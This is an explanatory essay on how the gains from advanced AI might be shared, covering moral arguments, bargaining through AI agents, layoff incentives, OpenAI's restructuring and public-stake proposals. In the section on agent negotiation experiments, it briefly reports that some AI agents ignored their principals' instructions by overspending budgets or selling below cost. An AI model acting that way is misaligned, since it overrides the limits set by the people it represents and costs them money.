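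The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Their patients may well have consented to treatment and gained from it, so each sale would count as a good bargain, but women elsewhere continued to die in difficult births. By contrast, after a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties.

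The first of the paper's five arguments draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. People have a claim to a technology if it is necessary for their health, food or education, or is the best feasible way to provide them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that many uses of AI may not yet be necessary in this sense. They also accept that the duty to meet this claim traditionally falls on states, though they argue that it can pass to others when states fail. The claim also ends once people's basic needs are met.

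Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such ceiling. Many philosophers reject its demanding form, which requires everyone to bring about the best overall result. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on a milder principle: if people can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves, they should. Advanced AI is very expensive to build, but they argue that the cost is small compared with the possible benefits. They grant that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too.

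The argument from birth starts with the luck of where a person is born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that such unfairness gives fortunate people a responsibility to help, but they acknowledge that others see the unfairness and don't accept that duty. A critic could also ask why fortunate people should help with technology rather than money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology has an unusually large effect on people's opportunities, and that governments are not making the cash transfers that might have the same effect.

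Their fourth argument is that AI is a product of the "global tree of knowledge". Developers rely on centuries of mathematics, and on the present work of teachers, miners and taxpayers. Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public good don't owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not passive, since they use public knowledge on an industrial scale to make money. It is less clear that young children or the inhabitants of remote islands have contributed. The paper's practical answer is to share the benefits with everyone, because nobody can trace all the contributions. It leaves open how much each person should get.

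The last argument concerns the rules of the world economy, which shape the lives of people who never chose them. Some of these rules protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poorer countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that companies that benefit from this system and can improve it share a duty to do so. They accept that the responsibility may lie first with wealthy nations. Philosophers also disagree about how much equality global justice requires.

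Together these arguments make a strong case against leaving anyone with nothing, but they do much less to establish how large a fair share is. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would accept free access, affordable market prices or a share of the profits, as long as people can use the benefit. A free chatbot, for example, does not directly help the two billion people without internet access.

The paper also separates a right to benefit from a right to govern. It states that people probably do have a say in how advanced technology is governed, but its five arguments are not meant to show this.

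### What inventors and investors can claim

Inventors can reply that they deserve a reward for their effort and skill, and investors that they deserve one for the risks they took. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh largely agree. The same article of the Universal Declaration that gives everyone a share in science also protects the material interests of authors. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that discovery depends partly on luck, as when a contaminated Petri dish led to penicillin. They accept that some people may deserve more than others, and reject only the claim that anyone is morally entitled to keep all the benefits.

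A property owner's claim is stronger, because an owner can normally refuse to share. But a property right puts a duty on everyone else to leave the thing alone, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask how one person's labour or invention could create that duty. The question is especially hard when many people contributed to the product. This suggests that a society has some freedom to decide what a company's property in its models includes, though it doesn't show that the company has none.

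The argument from incentives doesn't depend on desert or natural rights. If investors put 10 into each of ten AI companies and only one succeeds, that company must return 100 for them to break even. If the government took 80 of that 100, the investors would lose 80 overall and would probably invest less next time. But if the company returned 1,000, the government could take 800 and the investors would still double their money. The argument therefore supports only the return needed to attract investment. Nobody knows exactly how large that return is, and investors have a reason to exaggerate it.

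### Who should have a say?

The case for a right to govern often rests on the *affected-interests principle*, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Under this principle, households whose electricity bills would rise because of a data centre could take part in the decision, even if bargaining would leave them out because the developer needed nothing from them.

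But it is hard to decide who should take part. If only the people a decision actually affects may take part, nobody can list them until the decision has been made, and the decision may depend on who was on the list. If everyone that any possible option might affect may take part, almost everyone has a claim to a say in major AI decisions. A government's choice about chip exports could affect a hospital in Dhaka, a shareholder in Ohio and a factory worker in Taiwan. It also seems wrong to give someone with a trivial interest the same vote as someone who may lose a livelihood, but choosing how to weight the votes would itself require a fair decision.

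A narrower principle gives a say only to the people a law binds. This shortens the list of people who get a say, but it excludes foreigners who may suffer badly from a country's AI policy without being subject to its laws.

Future people have a great deal at stake in advanced AI, but they can't consent, refuse or offer anything in return. Present decisions may even affect which people are born. Someone living now could represent them, but choosing that person would be difficult, and future people could never dismiss a representative who served them badly.

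### When shared power increases the gains

Another argument for spreading power widely doesn't depend on anyone's right to a say. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) argues that spreading power widely can create larger gains from trade among people with different values. A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries.

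Suppose a million people have equal resources, and each values a private project a thousand times as much as a cause they all share. If everyone funds their own project, each gets a value of 1. If they all agree to fund the shared cause instead, each benefits from a million contributions worth a thousandth as much, for a total value of 1,000. A single owner of all the resources would have nobody to trade with and would spend everything on the private project. If fewer than a thousand people split the resources equally, the trade would leave them worse off.

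Coordination is essential, because each person does slightly better by letting the others pay. Someone who kept funding a private project while everyone else switched to the shared cause would get almost 1,001 instead of 1,000. If everyone reasons this way, each gets only 1. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses. If it requires only 90% to sign, people may refuse in the hope that enough others will sign. Forethought therefore favours governments that tax citizens to pay for the shared causes they vote for. This problem counts against relying on bargaining alone, since people who are free to refuse a deal can leave others to pay.

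The result also depends on what people want. If they give a fixed fraction of their income to moral causes, as many seem to do today, coordination doesn't increase their giving. If spending on private wants has diminishing returns, many people who can't coordinate may fund less of the shared cause than a single ruler would. People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a nationalist who values national benefits 100 times as much as global ones would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. Sharing power widely within rich countries might therefore do little for the Global Majority.

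### What bargaining needs from outside

Bargaining has a moral advantage over a gift or an order because each party can refuse. The parties judge their own interests, and each expects to gain from the deal. But consent means less when refusal would be disastrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only a fine line separates using violence to force people to agree from persuading them to accept bad terms because they face poverty. Mutual gain is also an easy standard to meet when people start with almost nothing, since nearly any offer would leave them better off.

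Fairer starting positions would make consent more meaningful. A court could make a company return what it had gained by fraud before negotiations began, in the spirit of Gauthier's proviso. A government could also guarantee a minimum income. Suppose an agreement would produce 100, and without one the workers would get 10 and the company 40. Splitting the gain of 50 equally would give the workers 35 in total. A guaranteed income of 30 that continued during the talks would raise their share to 45. The company would probably not agree to such a guarantee, so a government would have to impose it. If AI made the workers unnecessary to the company, they would get only the guaranteed 30, because they would have nothing left to bargain with.

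## Would markets spread the gains without a negotiated agreement?

People who have nothing to bargain with can still gain from a new technology as customers. Most households got refrigerators without negotiating over who should benefit from them, because competition brought the price down far enough for them to buy one. In 2004, the American economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in US business outside farming captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. By his estimate, they began with about 7%, and that share shrank by roughly a fifth each year as rivals caught up. Consumers received most of the rest through lower prices.

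In AI, rivals catch up within months. Much of the competitive pressure comes from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Any firm with suitable computers can sell access to such a model, so no seller can charge much more than it costs to run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026.

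Open models are also cheaper. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September was three points behind the best closed model, at 60% of the price. Some open models reach people whom a company would have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Through models like these and the free versions of the main chatbots, a great many people already benefit from AI without a negotiated agreement.

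A short lag limits what a company can charge for its older models, but a company that stays three months ahead can always charge extra for its newest one. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The lag may also be longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't study in advance. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, as Raschka points out.

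### Who keeps the rest

Nordhaus's 2% can still make a few people extremely rich. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year, its developers would get $200 billion at that rate. His figure is an average over a whole economy, so we can't use it to predict what share the owners of one unusual technology will keep. It also combines all consumers into one group, so the other 98% covers both a hospital chain that saves millions with AI and a cleaner who occasionally uses a free chatbot.

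The market for the best models is already concentrated. Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models, and the four highest-scoring models in Mozilla's September ranking were closed. AI could concentrate other industries too. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy well because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens the advantage this knowledge gives small and local decision-makers.

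One of the paper's examples is a café franchise. If the local manager is the only one who can learn the neighbourhood's tastes, the business does better when she owns the shop. Ownership strengthens her position in a dispute with head office, so she has more reason to learn what customers want. Once AI can extract the same knowledge from sales records, head office can own both the shop and the knowledge.

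Central ownership is then certain to produce more value in their model if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is how many times as valuable the manager's effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of her effort's value she could realise without head office. If she could realise half of it, the condition holds when joint direction makes her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. If she could realise none, any gain from joint direction is enough.

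Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this. They cite studies of growing concentration, some of which link it to information technology, but these studies don't yet include the effects of the far more capable AI their prediction is about.

Changes in labour's share of national income, the part that goes to pay rather than to profits, rent and interest, are just as hard to attribute. In the United States, the share began a long decline around 2000. In 2020, the economist David Autor and colleagues linked the fall to the growth of a few very productive "superstar" firms. Today's AI can't have caused a decline that began two decades before chatbots became popular, though AI might speed it up. Workers can also earn more while their share falls. If total income rises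 from 100 to 120 and pay rises from 60 to 66, labour's share falls from 60% to 55%.

Layoffs are more visible. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites reports that technology firms laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, with AI as a stated main cause in more than half the cases. An employer's explanation is weak evidence, since a company that hired too many people would rather blame AI than admit a mistake. It is better to compare workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI, and the paper cites early signs that entry-level workers are doing worst. Such comparisons can suggest who is losing work to AI, but they don't measure how the economy's income is divided between pay and profit.

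### The Coase theorem

Prices don't reflect a sale's effects on people outside it. In an earlier example, a data centre was worth 30 to a company and a town but raised other households' electricity bills by 50. In 1960, the British economist Ronald Coase argued that people affected in this way could sometimes make their own deal. The households could pay the company and the town 40 to cancel the project, leaving each side 10 better off than if it went ahead. If the law instead let the households block the project, the company and the town would need to offer at least 50 for permission. That is more than the project is worth to them, so the data centre wouldn't go ahead in either case.

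This is the *Coase theorem*. If rights are clear and bargaining is cheap enough, the parties will reach the efficient outcome no matter who starts with the rights. But the starting rights determine who pays. The households lose 40 in the first case and nothing in the second.

The costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal, known as transaction costs, usually hinder such bargains. Cancelling the data centre creates a joint gain of only 20, so the deal fails if contacting a million households, collecting their money and drawing up a contract would cost more than 20. Coase accepted that private bargaining fails among large numbers of people, and governments have often intervened for this reason.

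### A personal negotiator for everyone

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that personal AI agents could cut these costs enough for millions of people to bargain directly. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.

Each person's agent would learn their preferences through long use and express them to other agents as prices. The parents of a child with asthma might worry about diesel fumes, so their agent would quote a high price for driving a truck down their street. The truck's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, every agent along the way could drop its price to zero.

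Separate prices encourage owners to hold out, like those in an earlier example who each waited to be the last to sell. Krier proposes a bargaining club to solve this. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines these minimums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every homeowner gets the same payment. Krier argues that honesty should then be the best strategy, because exaggerating may prevent the deal and doesn't increase the exaggerator's payment.

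That isn't always true for the homeowner whose minimum sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, all of them must consent, and the developer would pay up to 100 in total. A common price of 30 costs the developer 90. If the third owner claims to need 33, the total rises to 99, the deal still goes through, and she gains 3. The club could remove the temptation to exaggerate by fixing a price in advance that members can only accept or refuse, but a badly chosen price would block some worthwhile deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite found a similar difficulty with a single buyer and seller, and software that negotiates faster doesn't remove it.

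A common price is also expensive when one owner is very reluctant. If 99 owners would each accept 10 and one needs 200, the developer would pay 1,190 in total by paying each owner separately, but 20,000 by paying them all the same amount.

Krier would discourage inflated demands by charging a regular fee to people who persist in them. The fee would be a percentage of the price they claim. At 2%, someone who claimed a home was worth $10 million in order to block a project would pay $200,000 each time the fee was due. A coalition that vetoed a project would also have to compensate people harmed by the veto, such as tenants who would otherwise have paid lower rents. The fee would deter bluffing, but an elderly owner who honestly could not bear to see the street change would have to pay it too.

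Finally, agents could form coalitions almost instantly. If a factory planned to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could join and name a single price. Like the eight traders in the glove market, people who lack the means to organise today could get better terms by bargaining as a group.

Krier replies to several objections. Agents would need computing power, but negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies. Governments could fund basic agents for people on low incomes, much as they fund public defenders, or give everyone an allowance of computing power. Escrow accounts and reputation systems, backed by courts, could enforce small deals. Krier accepts that nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen, so the state would still have to prohibit some actions outright. Krier also accepts that no outside court can make a government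 keep its promises.

Commenters on the essay at the Cosmos Institute raised other doubts. One noted that some friction is useful. The effort of applying for a job shows that the applicant wants it, but AI lets people send tailored CVs in bulk, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. Another argued that suppliers often have little to gain from haggling with individual customers, even when refusing might lose them the business. Cheap agents would make it easier to send a large company an offer, but they couldn't oblige the company to answer.

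### Wealth and starting rights

A price reflects how much money someone has as well as how much they care. Suppose a detour would cost a truck driver $1. Families on a rich street want $5 to put up with the fumes, so the driver takes the detour. Families on a poor street need the money and ask for only 50 cents, so the driver pays them and drives through. Everyone has consented, and the fumes end up where the poorer children live. Krier recognises the problem and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now.

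The essay's remedy is to settle questions about a community's values by equal votes and to use prices only for commercial matters. Someone would still have to decide which kind each question is, and some questions, such as whether to route trucks past a school, are plausibly both.

Starting rights can affect what happens as well as who pays. Suppose a family would want $3 to give up a right to clean air but could spare only 50 cents to buy clean air without that right. The truck takes the $1 detour if the family has the right, but comes through if it doesn't, because the family can't afford to pay for the detour. The simple version of the Coase theorem assumes there is no such gap between the two amounts. Krier calls the allocation of rights a constitutional choice, and would begin with existing law and let democratic politics revise it. For AI, existing law often doesn't settle who holds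 the rights. A translator's agent can sell permission to train a model on her work only if the law lets her refuse it.

### When one side has a better agent

Krier expects good agents to become as widespread as good phones, and says a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But experiments suggest that differences between agents can cost people money.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models negotiate the prices of real products, from electronics to cars and homes. Each model acted as both buyer and seller against every other model. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The team used 50 products and five budget levels, ranging from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost, and allowed up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

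As sellers, most models made roughly ten times as much total profit as the weakest, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much. The choice of seller affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer did. Changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was buying, while changing the buyer moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was selling. If newer models behave the same way, shops will gain more from good agents than shoppers will.

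Some agents also ignored their instructions by going over budget or selling below cost. Buyers with large budgets gave in sooner, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. All nine models are now well behind the best, so these mistakes may have become rarer. But Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models got better deals than smaller ones in the same family, which suggests that people who pay for more capable agents could keep an advantage even as all agents improve.

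Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let Claude agents trade for them without anyone approving individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. For comparison, the company ran three more versions of the market at the same time without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

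A seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average for the same item, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price in the market was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

The employees barely noticed which agent they had. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. These were volunteers from one company haggling over small sums, so the price gaps might be quite different elsewhere. But Anthropic assigned the agents at random, so the employees' own choices are unlikely to explain the gaps. The employees' failure to notice is a problem for Krier, who relies on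 customers to abandon bad agents, because customers can do that only if they can tell which agents are bad.

People may also lose out because others dislike dealing with AI, however well it bargains. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put people into groups of three to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle a round and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision, and players couldn't see their own labels. The analysis covered 2,234 participants from 776 groups.

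In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players with the human label. Players with the AI label joined agreements slightly less often (in 83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. The bias was present from the first offer, when players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.3 points on average and the supposed AI 2.4.

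The gap was almost the same in groups where the instructions described the AI players as acting for a human, though the data can't rule out that this description had a modest effect. A plan to guarantee everyone an agent could therefore still leave some people with less, even if they were represented in every negotiation.

The gap was 22 pence when two of the three players had the human label, but 12 pence when two had the AI label. The first people to send agents into human negotiations might therefore lose the most. When all three players had the AI label, they earned an average of 76.8 pence, fairly close to the 80.5 pence when all three had the human label. Godazgar and colleagues studied only an online sample in the United States, and real AI agents may bargain differently from people who carry an AI label.

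### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Perfect agents and free negotiation would still leave some problems unsolved. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms will replace too many workers with AI, even if they all foresee the damage, because workers are also customers. A firm that lays someone off keeps all the savings in wages, but every firm in the industry shares the loss of that person's spending. With ten equal firms, the firm that made the layoff bears only a tenth of that loss.

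Suppose ten firms share an industry's sales equally, and one of them replaces a worker who earns 100 with AI that costs 60. The firm saves 40. The worker finds other income of 25, so she is 75 worse off. If she would have spent 80% of that 75 on the industry's products, the industry's sales fall by 60. The firm's own sales fall by only 6, so it gains 34. But if all ten firms replace one worker each, every firm saves 40 and loses 60 in sales, which leaves it 20 worse off.

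| | Other nine firms keep their workers | Other nine firms replace one worker each |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its worker** | 0 | −54 |
| **This firm replaces one worker** | +34 | −20 |

Each firm is 34 better off if it replaces a worker, whatever the others do. All ten firms therefore do so, and each ends up 20 worse off than if they had all held back. They would do so even if they foresaw this result, because a firm that held back alone would lose 54 instead of 20.

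A monopolist would bear the full loss of 60, so it would keep the worker. Competition, which spreads gains through lower prices, therefore makes this problem worse. If each further job is harder to automate than the last, firms eventually stop automating, but still too late. With one set of illustrative values, firms in a highly competitive industry automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit.

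A firm's own workers can't easily prevent layoffs by bargaining. If they win severance pay of 20 per job, the firm's saving falls to 20, and its share of the lost sales falls to 4.4 because laid-off workers spend some of the severance. The firm still gains 15.6 from each layoff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that severance removes the distortion completely only if it replaces all the income that workers lose, which is 75 in this example. No firm would voluntarily pay 75 to save 40. Workers with a legal right to veto the layoff could insist on 75, and the firm would then keep them, so the result depends partly on what rights workers have at the start, as it did in Coase's own examples. Without a veto, workers could offer to accept lower pay, but that would also reduce their spending.

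The other firms bear 54 of the 60 in lost sales but take no part in these talks. Their workers don't either, because they are still paid and have no claim against the firm that made the layoff.

An agreement among all ten firms would cover the whole loss, but each firm would gain by breaking it. Rivals can't easily check how many tasks a firm has automated, and automation is costly to undo, so punishing a firm later for cheating would do little good.

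Even a contract that a court could enforce might not attract every firm. If nine firms signed, they would not replace workers, because together they would bear 54 of the loss from each layoff and save only 40. The tenth could stay outside, replace a worker and gain 34. Others would have the same reason to leave until only seven remained. If one of the seven left, the other six would start replacing workers again, because they would bear just 36 of the loss from each layoff, less than the saving of 40. The agreement could therefore survive with seven members. Compared with nobody automating, each member would be 18 worse off and each of the three outsiders 22 better off. Each member would be only 2 better off than with no agreement.

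Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for her, and find that it wouldn't solve the problem. They conclude that the obstacle is the firms' incentives, not the cost of negotiating, and favour a tax on automation instead.

The model's conclusion depends on laid-off workers losing income. If those workers soon found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too slowly. The gap also narrows if owners spend more of their profits on the industry's products. The measure of harm counts wages and profits in money, so it leaves out what buyers gain when prices fall. In the basic version of the model, firms produce as much after the layoffs as before, and the price drops until customers buy all of it. A laid-off worker may still be worse off, but the loss to society is smaller than the fall in money incomes.

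If the trap were operating on a large scale, profits should be falling in industries, such as customer support, where many competing firms were laying off workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that layoffs had not yet been large or fast enough to produce that pattern.

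## Why bargain when a government can tax, regulate or take ownership?

A tax on automation has an advantage over a pact among firms because it also binds firms that would refuse to sign. In the last example, each of the ten firms gained 34 by replacing a worker, while its nine rivals together lost 54 in sales. If the government charged 54 for every worker replaced, the gain of 34 would become a loss of 20, and each firm would keep its worker whatever the others did.

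Governments can also help people who have nothing to bargain with. Once AI made the workers in an earlier example replaceable, they could no longer bargain for a share, but a parliament could still tax the company and pay them 20. It could do the same for children, pensioners and people who care for relatives, who had no paid work to withhold.

Command can also be quick. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's technology in June 2026 and removed them on 1 July (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). It didn't need a vote in Congress or Anthropic's consent. Taxes usually take longer because a legislature has to pass them.

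Elections are another reason to prefer laws to deals. Voters who dislike a tax can remove the politicians who passed it, but they can't remove a company's negotiators. Altman accepts the principle, writing in the *Financial Times*, "Citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Still, elections are only a rough guide to what voters want on AI, since people vote on many issues at once.

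### Where command runs into trouble

Companies know much more than officials about what their technology can do and what a rule would cost them. A regulator who wants to limit a data centre's power use at peak hours may not know whether the limit would cost the company $5 million or $500 million. In negotiations, the company might offer something that helps the public as much but costs the company less, such as running its own generators on the busiest days. The company might also exaggerate its costs, so negotiating doesn't remove the government's disadvantage.

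Money and skilled people can also leave. Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 a year and could move to a country that would tax it 20, but moving would cost it the equivalent of 15 a year. Its home government can collect up to 35. If the government passes a law demanding 50, the company leaves and the government collects nothing. A few dozen researchers can move far more easily than a data centre, and they may be harder to replace.

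A law also has limited force outside the country that passed it. Brazil can tax what OpenAI sells to Brazilians, but its Congress cannot take half the company's shares. Most governments are in the same position with most leading AI companies, so they must negotiate for anything they can't get by controlling their own markets.

Finally, a government strong enough to take the gains can keep them for itself or misuse the control that comes with them. Officials who held half the votes in an AI company could press it to slant a chatbot's answers before an election. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby worried that a president could use public stakes in companies to help friends or family. A company's power to refuse such demands protects its owners and can sometimes protect the public too.

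A government can combine bargaining and command by negotiating while keeping the option to legislate if talks fail. A company that expects such a law will accept terms it would otherwise reject, because walking away is less attractive. The government may also prefer a deal, since a law could be slow, badly designed or vulnerable in court. This approach works only if the company believes the government can and would legislate.

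### OpenAI's restructuring

Two state attorneys general had that kind of power over OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In 2019 it created a company under the charity's control to raise money from investors. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and promised everything above the caps to the charity.

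In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The charity that controlled the company would have received shares and lost that control.

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, which for OpenAI was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Humanity can't go to court to enforce that purpose, so American states give attorneys general the job of protecting charitable assets. Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California could each have sued to block the restructuring if the charity was selling its assets too cheaply or abandoning its purpose. But they could not order OpenAI to adopt a structure they had designed, so they had to negotiate one.

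OpenAI was in more of a hurry than the attorneys general were. A funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won might have lasted past that date. Bonta, meanwhile, had to consider that the company might leave California, although Altman said he had told Bonta that it wouldn't threaten to.

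Civil society groups had no veto, so they tried to influence the two attorneys general who did. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of dozens of Californian charities, labour groups and community organisations, asked Bonta to make OpenAI transfer the full value of its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. California had a precedent from the 1990s, when the conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross produced large independent health foundations. Another campaign, Not For Private Gain, included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Its main concern was control, and it asked both attorneys general to keep the charity in charge.

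A rival offer also strengthened the case for a high price. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, bid $97.4 billion for the charity's controlling interest. OpenAI's board rejected the bid, but the offer would have made it hard to argue that the charity's assets were worth much less.

In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control. Under the final agreement in October, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new corporation, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also got the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%.

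The Foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also promised to notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance, and told Bonta that it would stay in California.

Critics say that the public lost the most valuable part of the old arrangement, the charity's claim to everything above the caps. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps limited investors and staff to a combined $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but its new 26% stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, plus whatever its right to further shares added. If OpenAI were worth $1.2 trillion, the charity would have received $200 billion under the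 old rules, and its new stake would be worth $312 billion. The new stake is better for the charity unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, which is the case the caps were meant for. The caps were also weaker than they looked, because OpenAI had reportedly agreed to let them rise by 20% a year from 2025.

The other complaint is that the Foundation is not independent enough of the corporation. Nearly all its directors also sat on the corporation's board, so largely the same people were running the company and supposed to restrain it. The agreement required only two Foundation directors to be outside the corporation's board within a year. Under the old structure, the duty to the mission came before profit in every decision, but in the new one it takes clear priority only on safety and security. A decision to raise the price of ChatGPT in poor countries, for example, would probably fall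 outside that rule.

Compared with the December 2024 plan, the campaigners won a great deal on formal control but much less on independence, which was EyesOnOpenAI's central demand. Nobody can know whether the attorneys general would have got more by suing. Musk did sue, and lost a case over whether Altman had abandoned OpenAI's mission, according to a video caption in Grinstein's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026). An attorney general would have had broader authority than Musk to sue on the public's behalf, but could still have lost.

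### A 50% levy or a 5% stake

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, and it decides how to spend the money from its shares. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the American public a direct stake in the whole industry. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. They would have 90 days to hand over half their equity to a public wealth fund, and smaller companies would have to do the same if they later reached the threshold. A company like Google would have to separate its AI business from the rest, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

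Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Labour, AI safety, privacy and public safety would each have one representative, and another seat would go to someone with expertise in managing large funds. The commissioners could use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought would hurt the public.

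Altman had been promoting a much smaller version for longer. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that he first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, and that later talks had centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part when the 5% proposal emerged in July 2026.

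Trump liked the general idea. In June he talked about the public getting "pieces" of AI companies and becoming "a partner", and said he would soon meet the companies (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). He didn't commit to a percentage. Support for a large stake crossed party lines. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NOTUS that the government should reject "tip money" and take 50%.

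Altman and Sanders met before the bill came out. Both wanted the public to share in the industry's profits, but Sanders told reporters that he wanted to go further than Altman and give people the power to "say no" to harmful developments. He also complained that conversations with AI companies were harder because they can spend money against their opponents in elections. That spending gives the companies leverage over the legislators who might threaten them with a law.

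Sanders's side had majority support in a survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% of whom favored making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc warns that the question's wording may have affected the answers. People can also like an idea in a survey without caring enough to change their vote, and a company will worry mainly about those who would.

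The threat of a levy could affect a voluntary offer. Suppose that AI companies are worth 100 in total, and that a levy would drive away some investment, reducing their value to 80, and take half of what remains. The public would get 40 and the owners would lose 60. If the levy has a 10% chance of becoming law, waiting for it is worth an average of 4 to the public and costs the owners an average of 6, so both sides would do better by agreeing on a 5% public stake. If the chance rises to 30%, the public should refuse anything below 12%, and the owners should accept up to 18%.

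These figures assume that the deal removes the threat. But Congress could accept a 5% stake and still pass the levy a few years later, so owners would have reason to offer less. Fear of Sanders's bill also can't explain Altman's first approach, which he made more than a year before Sanders introduced it, though the bill may have made other people take the offer more seriously.

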